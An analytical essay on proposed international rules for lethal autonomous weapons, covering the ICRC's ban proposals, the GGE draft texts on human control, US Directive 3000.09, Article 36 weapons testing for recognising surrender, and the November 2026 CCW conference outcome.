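The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording for the ban on targeting people. The wording would outlaw any lethal autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any whose target profile represents people. Another clause would restrict all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

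Together, these clauses would remove most cases in which a weapon has to interpret conduct or intent. The weapon could not target a man digging by a road or a requisitioned truck, so it would never have to determine whether the man is planting a bomb or whether the truck still carries soldiers.

Some failures would remain. A crew standing beside their tank with their hands up would still be in danger, because the tank is a military objective by nature. The weapon could still mistake an excavator for a howitzer, or fail to notice a bus stopping beside a radar. And since the clauses cover only weapons that select their own targets, a pilot could still lock a drone onto a soldier, lose the radio link, and be unable to call off the attack when the soldier surrenders.

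Such a ban would make the boundary between the two kinds of weapon very important. The experts' definition refers to a "specific group of targets", and their chair said in September 2026 that this means targets the attackers have determined, such as a particular formation. According to a United Nations transcript, a weapon that selects targets within a category still counts as autonomous. A weapon sent to attack "that platoon" might therefore fall outside the ban, while one sent to attack "infantry in that wood" would not, although soldiers in either group may surrender before the weapon arrives.

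The military drawback is that an army could not send an autonomous weapon against infantry, supply lorries or a command post in an ordinary office block. The army could still attack them with weapons that a person aims, so the rule would limit it most where jamming makes that difficult. Opponents also see a humanitarian drawback. In a 2018 working paper for the experts, the United States argued that autonomous functions could reduce harm to civilians, and that states should encourage such innovation rather than stigmatise or ban it.

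The ICRC replies that it is hard to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of violations. Its case is much stronger because it includes wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. An army can sometimes wait until civilians have left a front line, but there will always be wounded enemy soldiers there. The ICRC also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire these weapons, and better recognition of surrender on a battlefield would not prevent that.

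### Limiting the setting

A less drastic approach is to limit where and for how long a weapon can operate, on the assumption that it will sometimes misread what it senses. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its draft dated 18 December 2025, would have states limit "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements" and confine each weapon to a defined perimeter. The ICRC would go further and allow autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.

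Limiting a mission's duration leaves less time for a lawful target to become protected after someone last checked it, and limiting its area leaves fewer things that resemble the target. A cap on the number of strikes limits how often the weapon can repeat a mistake, though it does not prevent the first one. A weapon that mistakes tractors for howitzers could destroy one tractor if it is allowed one strike, and 20 if it is allowed 20.

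None of these measures protects a soldier who surrenders, even if the weapon's mission is short and confined to a small area. Keeping the weapon away from civilians also requires up-to-date knowledge of where they are, which can change as people return to their villages.

The limits would hamper an army most in towns and on long searches for mobile launchers whose position it does not know. At the experts' last session, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Canada said that such measures should depend on the context and that it did not consider them cumulative obligations. Bangladesh worried that phrases such as "can limit" would turn essential safeguards into options. The ICRC argued that the measures were already a bare minimum, since the draft set no maximum area or time and reflected how armed forces use existing weapons. It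 joined Portugal, Ireland and Egypt in asking the chair to put the number of engagements back into the text.

The draft would have required little because, as the ICRC pointed out, it gave no figures. With no maximum size, a "defined perimeter" could enclose a single runway or a whole province.

### Keeping a person able to intervene

The December draft states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. It says that states "should" operate them under a responsible chain of command, which includes "assessment of legal obligations by a human", particularly of the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. States should also ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change the parameters of its mission, for instance by learning as it goes, without human intervention. And they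 should ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

The clause on legal assessment does not specify when a person has to make the assessment. The ICRC, which holds that people must assess every possible strike before activating the weapon, can therefore accept the wording, and so can a government that wants lawyers to do most of the assessment while engineers are designing the weapon. The "and/or" matters more in the clause on aborting attacks, because a state could satisfy that clause with a self-destruct timer even if nobody could stop the weapon before the timer ran out.

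The draft also never mentions surrender or wounds. It expressly prohibits using these weapons to attack civilians, but it protects soldiers who are hors de combat only through its general requirement to obey the law of armed conflict.

The chair circulated another version on 5 June 2026. Its first paragraph, which Sari quotes, defines these weapons almost as the December draft did. A draft report followed in July. According to the ICRC, it required human judgement and control, backed by four measures, and required the weapons' operation and functioning to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The experts had previously removed similar wording, and Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) had asked them to restore it because those qualities make human control meaningful.

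In September, delegates discussed requiring people to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation" of the weapon, which came close to requiring that they be able to abort an attack. Singapore objected that this implied constant human control, which contradicted the idea of autonomy and was impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Israel said that people could exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it, without supervising it continuously. Türkiye took a similar view of the text as a whole.

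Singapore's example is a good reason to exempt missile defence, but not to reject the phrase for every weapon, since a rule could easily treat missile defence differently. An incoming missile cannot surrender or return to civilian use. A weapon that searches for tanks for two hours is much more likely to encounter a reason to call off the attack, and it gives people much more time to intervene.

The ICRC did not ask for constant control either. It told the session that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Its proposed treaty would also require effective supervision and timely intervention, which could prevent a mistaken strike when an operator can see the reason to stop and has time to act. This would not protect soldiers who surrender in the last seconds before a strike or after jamming has cut the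 link. It would also make each weapon depend on a radio signal and an operator's attention, and armies want autonomy so that they need less of both.

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September, their chair later told a preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026). The Washington Post, relying on unnamed sources and documents it had seen, reported afterwards that American and Russian diplomats had pushed through extensive deletions at the end. According to IANS's summary of the story, *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), they removed a requirement for people to review targets that AI had selected. Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026) dates the intensive revisions to the final 15 hours and reports that the diplomats also deleted the requirement for "predictable and reliable" operation. The two countries each brought about ten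 lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up, according to 谭's report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026).

### Relying on existing law

The United States and Russia argue that existing law is sufficient, ThePrint reported in March 2026. At the November conference, according to Jurist, the United States preferred non-binding norms to treaty prohibitions. Russia cited an earlier paper in which it said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests.

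They are right that no new treaty is needed to outlaw attacks on surrendering soldiers, since Article 41 of Additional Protocol I and customary law already prohibit such attacks with any weapon. But existing law does not settle how soon before a strike a person must check the target, or how much doubt should stop the strike. States that want a treaty say governments wrote the laws of war without automated targeting decisions in mind. Panama told the experts that human control is also necessary to determine who is legally responsible when the use of a weapon violates the law.

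Under this approach, each state decides for itself which recognition failures are acceptable. It restricts armies the least, because an army gives up only the uses that its own lawyers consider unlawful. How well it protects people depends on the state's testing and its willingness to act on bad results.

The best-known national rules are in US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last rewritten in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define what is appropriate. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon or require a person to approve each strike.

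The directive requires developers to verify a weapon's hardware and software and to test the weapon realistically, including against an enemy that adapts and uses countermeasures. If machine learning or another change alters how the system operates, they must test it again. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some supervised defensive weapons are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

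One clause requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time, an area and other operational constraints that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must terminate the engagement or obtain further input from the operator before continuing. Engineers can easily test this duty to abort, because a clock and a satellite receiver can detect most of the triggers. But a tank crew may surrender inside the permitted area and before the time runs out. The clause would then stop the strike only if the commander had included a ban on attacking surrendering crews among the constraints and the weapon could detect surrender.

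The directive may soon change. 谭 reports that in June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum ordering an update within 90 days, and that the government had published no new version by late September. 谭 also notes that several provisions of the 2023 directive resemble those that American diplomats reportedly had removed from the UN text. These positions can be consistent, since a government can accept a safeguard as its own policy and still refuse to let other states hold it to one. The main argument for putting such safeguards in a treaty is that a president can rewrite a directive in three months without anyone else's agreement.

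### What a weapons review would have to test

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires parties to review every new weapon to determine whether the law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States, which is not a party, reviews its weapons under its own policy. The December draft would extend such reviews to later changes that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets.

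Most weapons tests measure whether the weapon hits what it should. To show that a weapon also recognises reasons to stop, reviewers would need separate trials in which the correct response is to abort.

| Reason to stop | What the trials would vary | What would count as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Surrender | The signal, viewing angle, light, and whether the person still carries a rifle | Missing the signal, or recognising it too late to turn away |
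| Disabling wound | Posture, time since the injury, and how much of the body is visible | Attacking someone whose condition doctors classed as disabling |
| Change of use | Whether soldiers leave the vehicle in view or before the weapon arrives | Attacking because the vehicle still matches its profile |
| Approaching civilians | Their speed, and whether they start outside the camera's frame | Continuing after the expected harm exceeds the limit set for the mission |
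| Blocked view | Smoke, darkness and damaged sensors | Treating the lack of a visible signal as evidence that there is none |

The test should cover timing because recognition is useless if the weapon can no longer turn away. Suppose a drone flying at 30 metres a second needs one second to recognise raised hands and another 1.5 seconds to steer clear of the person. It must receive a usable image at least 75 metres away. With the wide-angle camera described earlier, a raised forearm is already only about one pixel thick at 50 metres. The drone would fail however good its software was, and the reviewers could work this out before anyone trained the software.

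Covering enough conditions would take the most testing. Showing that a weapon misses fewer than 1 in 100 surrenders takes roughly 300 flawless trials, or about 470 if it misses one, and those trials cover only one set of conditions. Six surrender signals, four kinds of light and weather, and three viewing angles make 72 combinations, which would require 21,600 trials at 300 each. Reviewers could test a random mixture of conditions instead, but a weapon could then score well on average even if it never recognised surrender at dusk.

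Simulation makes it practical to run that many trials, and the December draft allows "realistic simulations" as part of testing. Reviewers would still need enough live trials with actors to check that the weapon performs as it did in the simulator. People who did not train the software should design the trials, because those who did may test only the signals it was trained to recognise. Reviewers would also have to include many lawful targets, because otherwise a weapon that aborted every attack would get a perfect score.

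A weapon that failed would not necessarily be unlawful. Article 36 requires states to determine whether a weapon's use would be prohibited in "some or all circumstances", so reviewers could approve it for use against uncrewed targets and forbid its use against vehicles with crews. Commanders would then have to know about the restriction and obey it. Outsiders would struggle to check any of this, because states do not have to publish their reviews. The December draft only encourages states to exchange relevant practices voluntarily, and makes allowances for national security and commercial secrecy.

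### The November 2026 conference

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument, and its director told Edwards that only about a dozen opposed one, including the United States, Israel and Russia. Jurist reports that by the middle of the conference, the group had recorded 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort to add a binding protocol to the convention.

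A majority backed a proposal to negotiate such a protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how supporters first made concessions on whether the result would be binding. At about two o'clock on the morning of Saturday 21 November, the draft still committed states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

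Løvold, who favours a treaty, calls the outcome a non-committal process that gives Russia and the United States a veto over binding rules. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended it as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. Both descriptions are fair, because the experts now have their first mandate to write an instrument and not just its possible elements, but nobody has agreed what it must contain.

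The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft it. They are also due to recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, a decision the parties postponed until the drafting is finished. The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one outside the convention, where Russia and the United States would have no veto. That is how most states came to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997, a year after talks within the convention had produced only restrictions. Russia and the United States did not join the mine ban, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced in 2025 that they were leaving it because of the threat from Russia.
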